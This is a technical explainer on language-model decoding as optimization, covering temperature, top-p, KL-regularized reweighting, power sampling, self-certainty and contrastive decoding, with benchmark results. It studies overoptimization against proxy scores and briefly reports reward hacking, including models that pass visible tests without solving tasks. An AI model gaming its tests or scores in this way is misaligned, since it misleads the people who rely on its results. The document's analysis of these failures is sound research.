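# Decoding as optimization, and the risks of optimizing outputs against internal signals

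## What a decoder does and how it can be written as an optimization problem

A large language model is a neural network that takes in some text and produces a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A decoder is the procedure that turns those probabilities into an answer. The simplest decoder picks one piece, appends it, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats until the answer ends. Other decoders try to raise a numerical score, either by guiding the text as it is generated or by generating several answers and keeping one. The score may come from a second network that grades answers, or from the generating model's own probabilities and internal computations. This kind of decoding is optimization, and optimizing an imperfect score can raise the score while making the answers worse. Researchers know this failure best from training. Whether it also appears during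 generation depends on the score, the search method and the amount of search.

### From text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some 10,000 to 100,000 entries. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, describes the path from text to probabilities. The network passes the text through a stack of layers. Each layer leaves a vector of numbers at every position, a running summary of the text up to that point, and these inner numbers are the model's activations. From the last layer's vector the network computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

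p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where s(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Nobody could list all these products, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens, by Aboulalaâ's count.

A high probability means that a text is typical of the writing the model learned from. It does not directly measure truth, because the model is trained only to predict text, and a common misconception can be very probable.

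### Picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It tends to fall into repetitive loops, because each likely choice makes the same choice more likely next time. It also doesn't always find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A, so its text has a probability of at most 0.30, while the best text starting with B has a probability of 0.36.

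Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a strip divided into one piece per token, with the length of each piece proportional to the token's probability. Sampling can therefore pick from the long tail of implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly include at least one, and the model will condition every later token on that mistake.

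Three common settings control how often the decoder samples low-probability tokens. Temperature divides all logits by a number T before the softmax. A T below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and a T above 1 flattens the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model's distribution is concentrated and more when it is flat.

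Deployed chat systems in 2026 usually combine temperature with top-p, though some developers no longer let users change these settings. Moonshot AI fixes both settings for its model kimi-k2.6. According to OpenRouter, which relays requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-k and top-p.

### One template for many decoders

These rules look like a drawer of unrelated tricks. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, argue that they are solutions to one problem. A decoder, in their account, first chooses a probability distribution q over the next token and only then draws from it. It chooses the q that solves

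maximize Σ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q), with q restricted to an allowed set C.

The first term is the expected score, here the average logit under q. Ω is a regularizer that penalizes some property of the distribution, such as being too concentrated, and λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty's weight. The set C defines any hard restrictions.

Greedy decoding is the case λ = 0. Without the penalty, the problem is to choose q to maximize the average of the logits weighted by q. This average can't exceed the largest logit, and it reaches it only when q puts all its weight on the top token (or on tokens tied for the top).

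Softmax sampling comes from a penalty on low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and its negative is Ω(q) = Σ q(v) log q(v). To solve the problem, attach a multiplier η to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each q(v) to zero:

s(v) − λ(1 + log q(v)) = η.

Rearranging gives q(v) as a constant times exp(s(v)/λ). The probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the constant, and the result is softmax with temperature λ. No token has probability zero, because the slope of q log q goes to minus infinity as q approaches zero, so moving a small enough amount of probability onto an unused token always raises the objective.

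A vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0 shows the numbers.

| Decoder | Logit 3 | Logit 2 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (λ = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Top-k with k = 2, temperature 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Quadratic penalty, λ = 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the softmax distribution has an expected score of 2.64 and an entropy of 0.71, for a total of 3.35. Greedy decoding has a score of 3 and zero entropy, for a total of 3. A uniform distribution has a total of 2.77.

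Top-k and top-p enter through C as constraints on the support, the set of tokens that may have nonzero probability. Top-k forces q(v) = 0 outside the k most probable tokens, and top-p does the same outside its own set. The entropy penalty then produces a softmax over the remaining tokens. In the example, top-p keeps the first two tokens with p = 0.9 and only the first with p = 0.7. The designer chooses these cutoffs before the optimization starts, so the template does not explain why the tail should be cut there. Sparsemax, in the last row of the table, instead uses the penalty Ω(q) = ½ Σ q(v)², whose slope stays finite at zero, so the optimization itself drops the weakest token.

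Another regularizer matters more for the rest of the subject. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) ).

The KL divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts weight where p has little. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The temperature-0.5 distribution has a KL divergence of 0.09 nats from the temperature-1 distribution in the table, and the greedy choice has 0.35. When a decoder penalizes KL divergence from the unmodified model, called the base model, any departure from that model incurs a penalty.

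When the score is the model's own logits, this penalty is equivalent to changing the temperature, as Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026) show in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*. The solution q(v) is proportional to p(v) exp(s(v)/λ), and p(v) is proportional to exp(s(v)). At λ = 1, q(v) is therefore proportional to exp(2s(v)), which is the temperature-0.5 row of the table. The penalty has a different effect from changing the temperature only when the score comes from another source.

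### Scores that stand in for quality

People want answers with true quality, such as a correct proof, code that works or advice that helps. A decoder can rarely compute true quality, so it uses a proxy score, a number it can compute that tends to rise with quality. One common source is a reward model, a separate network that grades answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers collect pairs of answers, record which one people preferred, and train the network to give the preferred answer a higher score. The other source is an internal signal, a score computed from the generating model's own probabilities, layers or activations. For example, a probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property such as correctness from the activations. To find out whether a proxy score has misled a decoder, experimenters compare the score with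 a stronger evaluator or with answers they can check.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward hacking, which arises in training, as behaviour that maximizes the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. It connects this behaviour to Goodhart's law, the principle that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong optimization. A typical case is a model that learns to pass the visible tests of a programming task without solving the task. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark in which the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning. The comparison covers one pair of models under one protocol, so it suggests that training affects the exploit rate but does not establish how large the effect is in general.

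### Optimizing over whole answers

Most proxy scores grade complete answers, and the template extends to them. Let π(y) be the probability that the base model gives to answer y, and r(y) the proxy score. The decoder now looks for a distribution over answers that solves

maximize (expected r under q) − (1/β) KL(q‖π).

The calculation runs as before, with answers in place of tokens, and *EXACT* (2026) carries it out step by step. The solution is

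q*(y) = π(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π(y) exp(β r(y)) over all answers.

The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the base model by an exponential of its score, then rescales the results. The weight β corresponds to 1/λ in the token-level template, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure toward high scores. Notation varies between papers, so readers comparing settings have to check which convention applies. *EXACT*, for example, puts β in front of the penalty, which turns the factor into exp(r/β). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula through the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and control theory to language models, whose researchers largely rediscovered it. Training with human feedback commonly uses the same objective, with the KL penalty there to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's errors.

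Suppose one answer has a base probability of 1% and a proxy score of 1, and every other answer scores 0. Reweighting raises that answer's probability to 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 5, and more than 99% at β = 10. The KL divergence from the base model is 2.1 nats at β = 5 and 4.6 at β = 10. This is a large gain for a moderate shift if the answer really is the best one, but if the proxy score is wrong, the decoder has made a rare bad answer the usual one. The formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses the proxy score and not true quality. The values of β used in research can be higher still. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (Rowan and Khisti, 2026) reports experiments at β = 20, where a score advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's relative probability by more than seven.

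A decoder can also match target scores instead of maximizing them. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) did this in an earlier version of the idea that works on whole texts. It looks for the distribution that stays closest to the base model while matching human text's average scores on measures such as repetition and coherence. The solution has the same exponential form, but its weights are set to meet these targets, so the method doesn't push measured coherence above the level of human writing.

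### Why decoders approximate the reweighted distribution

A decoder generally can't draw from q* directly, because computing Z requires scoring every possible answer. Generating token by token does not avoid this sum. When the score applies to the whole answer, the right probability for the next token depends on all the possible continuations. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write this dependence as a lookahead term, which is a sum over all continuations, and estimate it by generating a few of them. Rowan and Khisti point out that a decoder can draw directly if it samples and scores exactly one token at a time, because the sum then has only as many terms as the vocabulary.

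The usual way round is to sample several answers from the base model, give each the weight exp(β r), and draw one of them in proportion to its weight. Statisticians call this sampling-importance-resampling. (Best-of-n, which returns the answer with the highest score outright, is its hard-edged relative.) As the number of candidates N grows, the result approaches q*. Rowan and Khisti quote a bound on the remaining gap:

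KL(q*‖actual output) ≤ log( 1 + V/N ),

where V is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. The more unequal the weights, the more candidates the decoder needs. In the 1% example at β = 5, V is about 35, so the bound is 1.2 nats with 16 candidates and 0.03 with 1,000.

The approximation also changes the optimization pressure, which is how strongly the decoder favours high proxy scores. With 16 candidates, the 1% answer is missing from the pool in 85% of attempts, so the decoder can return it at most 15% of the time, compared with 60% under the exact formula. A small pool therefore limits how often the decoder returns rare answers, whether they are good or the proxy overrates them. Two decoders with the same β may apply quite different optimization pressure.

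### Designing a decoder from an objective

The template can also be used to design new decoders, by writing the desired behaviour as a regularizer and solving for q. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues designed Best-of-K this way for systems that draw K samples and then vote or select. If a token has probability q(v), the chance that it appears at least once in K independent draws is 1 − (1 − q(v))^K. Best-of-K rewards a high sum of these chances, weighted by how desirable each token is, and uses a KL penalty to keep the distribution near the model's. The reward has diminishing returns, so it favours low-probability alternatives over tokens that would appear anyway. The problem has no closed-form solution, so the decoder takes about five small optimization steps per token. This raised the running time on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, from 15.8 to 16.9 seconds.

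On that benchmark, Best-of-K raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 53.0% with ordinary sampling to 71.6% at temperature 0.9, where ordinary sampling did worst. At temperature 0.25, ordinary sampling reached 72.6%, and the three Best-of-K settings scored between 71.6% and 72.8%. The best result at any temperature was 74.2% for Best-of-K and 73.4% for top-k, a difference of four problems out of 500.

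Best-of-K thus greatly reduces the harm from a badly chosen temperature, but the coverage term may contribute little to this. Its weight in the objective is only 0.001 to 0.025 across the three settings. The rest of the objective is expected logit minus a KL penalty, which, by the later derivation of Ji, Khamis and colleagues, amounts to lowering the temperature. Lowering the temperature would by itself produce the observed pattern of large gains at 0.9 and almost none at 0.1. An ablation without the coverage term would show how much that term contributes.

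*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* extends this design idea by combining several regularizers in one objective, each with its own weight. On MATH500, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B with only a KL penalty solved 64.4% of problems on a single try and 88.4% within sixteen tries. With only a "diversity" term, which favours tokens whose logits are moderately below the highest logit, it solved 56.0% and 91.0%. With both, it solved 64.4% and 90.0%, matching the KL penalty's single-try accuracy and keeping over half of the diversity term's advantage within sixteen tries. Across the experiments, the largest gain over a standard sampler was 10.6 percentage points for one try and 5.1 for sixteen, so the objectives mostly made the model more likely to produce correct answers it could already find, and did less to help it find new ones.

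### Whether the score deserves to be maximized

Writing a decoder as an optimization problem makes its score, penalty and constraints explicit, so readers can examine whether each is worth having. It doesn't show that the decoder is good, because the mathematics takes the score as given. Any distribution is the optimum of some objective, such as minimizing KL divergence from that distribution, so even a bad decoder can be written this way.

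In the composable-decoding experiments, Ji, Khamis and colleagues raised the weight λ on the diversity term alone from 0.5 to 2. The diversity measure rose, as the objective required, but single-try accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.8%. This is overoptimization, in which a proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. It happened without a reward model, using only a formula over the model's own logits. Splitting the weight equally between diversity and a KL penalty kept accuracy at 57.0% at λ = 2. Most of that benefit seems to have come from halving the diversity weight rather than from the penalty, since the diversity term alone at a weight of 1 had given 56.0% accuracy.

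## Using the model's own probability or confidence as the score

The simplest internal signal is the probability the model assigns to a text. It takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes every token's probability. Decoders usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum, called the log-probability, ranks texts in the same order and avoids numbers too small for a computer to store.

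### Searching for the most probable text

Beam search is the standard way to look for high-probability text. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, and that number is called the beam width. At each step it extends every partial text with each possible next token, then keeps the extensions with the highest log-probabilities. A width of 1 is greedy decoding. In the earlier example with first tokens A and B, a beam of width 2 keeps both, so it finds the more probable text that greedy decoding missed. A wider beam explores more candidates but doesn't guarantee finding the most probable text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, judge that beam search is better suited to translation and summarization, where the output length is fairly predictable, than to dialogue or stories.

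Even in translation, finding more probable text can make the output worse. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search and ran it on a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search had masked this problem because it missed the most probable output in most cases, even with a beam width of 100. They imposed a minimum length and traced the empty translations to a bias toward short outputs.

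Moderately wide beams also make translations worse. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) plots BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against beam width for one model. BLEU peaks at a width of 10 and then falls as the outputs become too short. Researchers call this the beam search curse. According to *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), many attribute it to the length bias, and others to the models' architecture or training. Good translations may still rank near the top. In a case study in *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), the empty output ranked first and the best translation tenth.

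In open-ended writing, the typical failure is repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that wider beams produced steadily shorter texts, while the number of distinct three-word sequences stayed constant and far below that of human writing. In its sample texts, only ordinary sampling and top-p sampling avoided repetitive loops. Training data is part of the cause: *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output. Reducing the model's attention to repeated words during training greatly reduced the loops.

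### Why the most probable text is unusual

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But getting 60 heads in some order is far more likely than getting all heads, because about 10^28 sequences have 60 heads. Ordinary writing likewise mixes predictable words with less predictable ones, and a decoder that maximizes probability removes the less predictable ones.

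A second bias is toward short outputs, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. An empty output with a probability of 0.001 scores higher, even though 99.9% of the probability is on translations that aren't empty.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes this direct penalty on length. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, compared the two scores on MATH500 by sampling several low-temperature answers from Qwen2.5-7B and keeping the one with the highest score. With the pretrained model, selecting by total log-probability gave 62.6% accuracy, no better than the 63.1% of a single low-temperature sample, while selecting by the average per token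 gave 67.2%. With the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, the two scores gave 75.9% and 77.0%, against 75.4% for a single sample. Both the difference between the scores and the gain from selection were smaller after instruction tuning.

### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A decoder can favour probable answers without always choosing the most probable one by sampling from the power distribution, which gives each answer y a probability proportional to π(y)^α, where π is the base model's distribution and α is greater than 1. At α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is a case of the reweighting rule π(y) exp(β r(y)), with the log-probability as the proxy score r and α = 1 + β, so α sets the optimization pressure.

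For a single token, sampling from the power distribution is the same as lowering the temperature, but for whole answers it isn't. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the difference with a two-token example, adapted here. Suppose the possible answers are *ab*, with probability 0.44, and *ba* and *bb*, with 0.28 each. At α = 2, the power distribution gives *ab* a 55% chance. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first token, 0.44 for *a* and 0.56 for *b*, giving *ab* a 38% chance. As *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains, temperature adjusts each next token without considering what may follow, while the power distribution gives little weight to openings whose continuations are all uncertain.

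As with other reweighted distributions over whole answers, a decoder can only approximate this one. Karan and Du do so with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method (MCMC), which repeatedly revises a draft at random:

1. The model extends the draft by a block of 192 tokens.
2. The decoder picks a random position in the draft, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The decoder accepts or rejects the new version, using the ratio of the two versions' probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each one.
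4. After ten such revisions, the decoder moves on to the next block.

This method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With α = 4, it raised the MATH500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% of a version trained by reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone raised accuracy to 69.0%, achieving more than three quarters of that gain without any search over whole answers.

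Later samplers are faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which extends many partial answers in parallel, copying those with high weights and dropping the rest. The paper reports accuracy comparable to the Markov chain's at 7 to 40 times the speed.

Talwar and colleagues argue that these methods search for probable text and never reach the power distribution. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 partial answers, the final answers had only six distinct beginnings. They also tested a much simpler rule that generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps and duplicates the four most probable. With the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, this rule scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC.

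*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting 65.0% for best-of-n and 70.8% for its own sampler in the same setting. But Talwar and colleagues found that plain best-of-n also trailed Power-SMC on this model, at 67.2%, and that only periodic selection closed the gap. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, periodic selection did worse than low-temperature sampling with all three models they tested.

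To test the power distribution itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, because short answers have higher total probabilities. The approximate samplers had avoided this failure because they did not reach their target distribution, much as narrow beams had kept translation systems from producing empty outputs. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse, and it reached 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method they tried. With another instruction-tuned model, Phi-3.5-mini, matching the distribution more closely gave 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%.

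Repetition also appears on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied the Markov chain method to pretrained Qwen3 models. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, it did not consistently improve accuracy, and the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 problems fell from 20.0% to 16.7%. That drop is one problem in thirty. The change in the text was clearer, with the share of AIME answers ending in repetition rising from 6.7% to 13.1% and the share with no final answer rising from 12.2% to 22.4%.

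Sharpening can also conflict with majority voting, in which a decoder samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy measures do not describe how probability is spread over reasoning paths and answers. Suppose six derivations, each with a probability of 0.1, lead to the right answer, and one with a probability of 0.4 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has 60% of the probability, so it wins a vote over many samples. At α = 2, its share falls to 27% and the wrong answer wins.

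### Scoring finished answers by confidence

Log-probability depends only on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, while confidence measures depend on how concentrated the model's whole next-token distribution is at each position. One such measure is token entropy, the entropy of that distribution, where lower values mean more confidence.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed another. For an answer of m tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

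self-certainty = −(1/(mV)) Σ Σ log( V p_i(v) ),

where the sums run over positions i and vocabulary entries v. This is the KL divergence of the uniform distribution from the model's distribution, averaged over the answer. It is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the model rules tokens out.

Entropy depends mostly on the probable tokens, while self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally and so depends heavily on the improbable ones. The three-token example with logits 3, 2 and 0 has an entropy of 0.71 and a self-certainty of 0.58. Moving 90% of the weakest token's probability to the strongest lowers entropy only to 0.59 but raises self-certainty to 1.34.

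Kang and colleagues sampled n answers per question and returned the one with the highest self-certainty. They compared this with majority voting and with a weighted vote, in which the answer ranked r by self-certainty counts as (n − r + 1)^1.2 votes. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on that set's medium-difficulty problems for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes long solutions.

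| Model | n | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4 | 83.3% | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16 | 83.7% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 64 | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.1% |

Selection by self-certainty beat greedy decoding, which scored 48.0% and 77.5%, but it gained little from extra samples. For the reasoning model, going from 4 to 64 samples added 0.8 points with self-certainty and 4.0 with majority voting. Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as writing code, where voting is impossible because nearly every sample is different. On code, it beat greedy decoding with both models Kang and colleagues tried. They did not compare it with reward models in these tests, but they cite earlier work in which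 well-trained reward models outperformed majority voting.

They also tried grouping the samples by final answer and returning the answer with the highest average self-certainty. Accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64. This is probably because averaging ignores how often an answer occurs, so a wrong answer that appears once with unusually high certainty can be selected, and a larger pool contains more of these. Unlike self-certainty, the simpler confidence measures all stopped improving or got worse beyond 16 samples on another mathematics benchmark, and the average log-probability tended to favour outputs that contained no answer.

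A decoder can also apply self-certainty before the answer is finished. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) samples two, four or eight candidates for each reasoning step and keeps the one with the highest self-certainty. With models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this matched or beat majority voting on MATH500 at similar token budgets. The budgets were small, so we can't tell from this result how the method behaves under stronger optimization pressure.

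### The same score under different decoders

Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested each of four internal scores with three families of decoder: picking the best of 100 candidates, sampling from a reweighted distribution, and voting. They used the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B on MATH500. Two scores were based on the answer's probability, one averaged per token and the other raised to the fourth power. The third, a contrastive score, compared the answer's probability under two prompts. For the fourth, self-verification, the model read its own solution, and the score was calculated from the probabilities it gave to a tick and a cross as its verdict.

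The table shows the average accuracy of a single sampled answer. Without guidance, it was 48.8% for the pretrained version and 80.1% for the chat version.

| Score | Pretrained, MCMC | Pretrained, SMC | Chat, MCMC | Chat, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per token | 49.8% | 50.1% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Fourth power of probability | 54.0% | Text did not stop | 80.9% | 82.2% |
| Contrastive | 37.9% | 35.6% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
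| Self-verification | 55.2% | 33.7% | 81.5% | 81.1% |

With the pretrained model, self-verification gave the best result under one sampler and the worst under the other, SMC, which has to score unfinished solutions and permanently discards low-scoring ones. SMC reduced the number of distinct answers per question from about 98 to 13, so few alternatives remained when the score was wrong. The chat model's results differ by at most about two points, perhaps because instruction tuning had already concentrated its probability on correct answers.

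The ranking of the scores changed again with weighted voting. The fourth-power score worked well under MCMC, but accuracy fell sharply when Cheng and colleagues used it to weight votes from the pretrained model. With this score, two answers whose log-probabilities differ by 5 get weights that differ by a factor of about 500 million, so one candidate decides the vote. Self-verification scores vary much less and gave the most reliable weighted votes. They were also the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones for both versions of the model. Some of this advantage may come from the verification prompt, which includes instructions to reject solutions that loop or lack a properly formatted answer. The study also covers only one small model family and one benchmark.

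### When confidence tracks correctness

The case for these scores is that models tend to be more confident when they are right. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested this with five recent reasoning models on AIME and GPQA. When they compared two questions, average self-certainty was higher for the one the model answered more accurately 73% of the time. When they compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, it was higher for the correct one only 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. The second figure matters more for decoding, because a decoder has to choose between answers to the same question. That figure ranged from 67% for Qwen3-8B to 53% for GPT-OSS-20B. On the same comparison, entropy averaged only 53% across the models.

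Pooling answers to different questions hides this weakness. For a related score, the gap between the highest and twentieth-highest logits, the pooled figure was 80%, but the figure for pairs of answers to the same question was 58%. About 99% of the pooled pairs compared answers to different questions, so the pooled figure mostly measured how well the score separated easy questions from hard ones.

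Confidence also depends on the form of the text. Zhou and colleagues found higher certainty on digits, mathematical symbols, punctuation and the later fragments of long words than on ordinary words. An answer can therefore score higher because it contains more symbols, even if its reasoning is no better.

Certainty was more useful when applied lightly. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens determined how many solutions to sample for each question, and certainty over the last 500 weighted the votes. This method scored 79.5%, against 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 solutions, and used 18% as many tokens. Most of the benefit came from using fewer tokens, since the weighting added only about one point.

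Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived a condition for when sharpening helps. Let P be the chance that a sample from the power distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, both measured under that distribution. Then

dP/dα = P (1 − P) δ.

The formula holds because raising α increases an answer's relative weight at a rate equal to its log-probability. Accuracy therefore rises only while correct answers have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. As α grows without limit, accuracy depends only on whether the most probable correct answer is more probable than the most probable wrong one.

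When a model is confidently wrong, more search makes a correct answer less likely. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and another wrong answer 0.2, sharpening lowers the chance of a correct answer from 30% at α = 1 to 24% at α = 2 and 11% at α = 4. Sampling more candidates and keeping the most probable has the same effect, because a larger pool is more likely to contain the most probable wrong answer.

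Sharpening can also help at first and then do harm. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.35, and 35 other wrong answers have 0.01 each. Mild sharpening suppresses the 35 unlikely answers and raises accuracy from 30% to a peak of 42% near α = 1.9. Beyond that hacking threshold, further sharpening shifts probability from the right answer to the leading wrong one, and accuracy falls to 35% at α = 4 and 8% at α = 16.

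The best α therefore differs from question to question. When Xiao and colleagues tested 20 MATH500 problems, one did best at α = 16, while another already reached perfect accuracy at α = 2. Their decoder adjusts α for each question by checking whether the answers its samples agree on are also the more probable ones. This improved on a fixed α across mathematics, code and science questions. But agreement is another internal signal and can fail in the same cases as probability. If most samples share a wrong answer that is also the most probable, the check will favour more sharpening.

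## Contrasting two models or two layers

A decoder that maximizes probability produces stock phrases and repetition as well as correct answers, because all of them can be highly probable. Contrastive decoders try to separate the correct answers from the rest by favouring tokens whose probability rises from a weaker next-token distribution to a stronger one. The weaker distribution may come from a smaller model or from an early layer of the same model, in which case the whole score is an internal signal.

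### Subtracting a weaker model

Small language models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, turned this difference into a score. They call the large model the expert and the small one the amateur, and score each candidate token v by

score(v) = log p_expert(v) − log p_amateur(v).

On Wikipedia passages, repetitive text had a much higher log-probability under the expert than human writing did (−0.79 per token versus −3.20). The contrastive score reversed the order, with 0.21 for repetitive text and 0.62 for human writing. Ordinary sampled text scored 0.59, so the contrastive score barely separates it from human writing.

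On its own, this score also favours nonsense. If the expert gives a sensible token a probability of 0.6 and the amateur gives it 0.4, the score is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the expert gives another token a probability of 0.00001 and the amateur gives it 0.000000001, both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio is 10,000, so the score is 9.2. In an example from Li and colleagues, the highest-scoring token was the fragment "NetMessage", with a score of 10.6 and an expert probability of about three in a billion.

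The opposite error occurs with easy tokens. After the first fragment of "unicorn", both models give the second fragment a probability close to 0.99, so its score is 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations.

The remedy for both errors is a filter that keeps a token only if

p_expert(v) ≥ α × (the expert's highest token probability),

with α = 0.1 in the experiments. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the filter removes every token below 0.06. If the top token has more than about 0.91, the others share less than 0.09 between them and none can reach a tenth of the top one. Only one candidate is then left, and the contrast has no effect.

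Li and colleagues tested the filter by removing it, using the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL as the expert. The output's MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Its lexical diversity score rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0, because strings of unrelated tokens never repeat.

With the filter in place, a beam search of width 5 on the contrastive score worked well. Averaged over the tests, human judges preferred it to top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. For stories from GPT-2 XL, however, more judges found top-p sampling more fluent. Beam search also had a higher MAUVE score than sampling from the same contrastive score, 0.92 against 0.85. So at this width, searching for a high contrastive score did not cause the degeneration that comes from searching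 for high probability.

The amateur must have the expert's faults in a stronger form. When Li and colleagues used the same model in both roles, the output was highly repetitive. When they used a simple model of three-word sequences as the amateur, MAUVE was only 0.73. On summarization, using a small model as the amateur gave worse results than plain beam search, because the small model's most probable summaries were already good and the contrast penalized them.

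### Setting the strength of the contrast

The original score ignores the expert's own probability once a token has passed the filter. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, keep that probability and add a strength β:

q(v) ∝ p_expert(v) × (p_expert(v) / p_amateur(v))^β.

The new score is (1 + β) times the expert's logit minus β times the amateur's. At β = 0 the decoder uses the expert alone, and as β grows it approaches the original method. This is the reweighting rule applied one token at a time, with the expert as the base model and the log ratio as the proxy score, so β controls how strongly the decoder optimizes the proxy.

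A made-up case with three tokens shows how β and the filter interact. The expert gives the correct token a probability of 0.35, a common mistake 0.60 and an odd token 0.05. The amateur gives them 0.175, 0.82 and 0.005, so the expert-to-amateur ratios are 2, 0.73 and 10. The table gives the probability of choosing the correct token.

| β | No filter | Filter with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 37% |
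| 0.5 | 42% | 49% |
| 1 | 43% | 61% |
| 2 | 21% | 81% |
| 4 | 1% | 97% |

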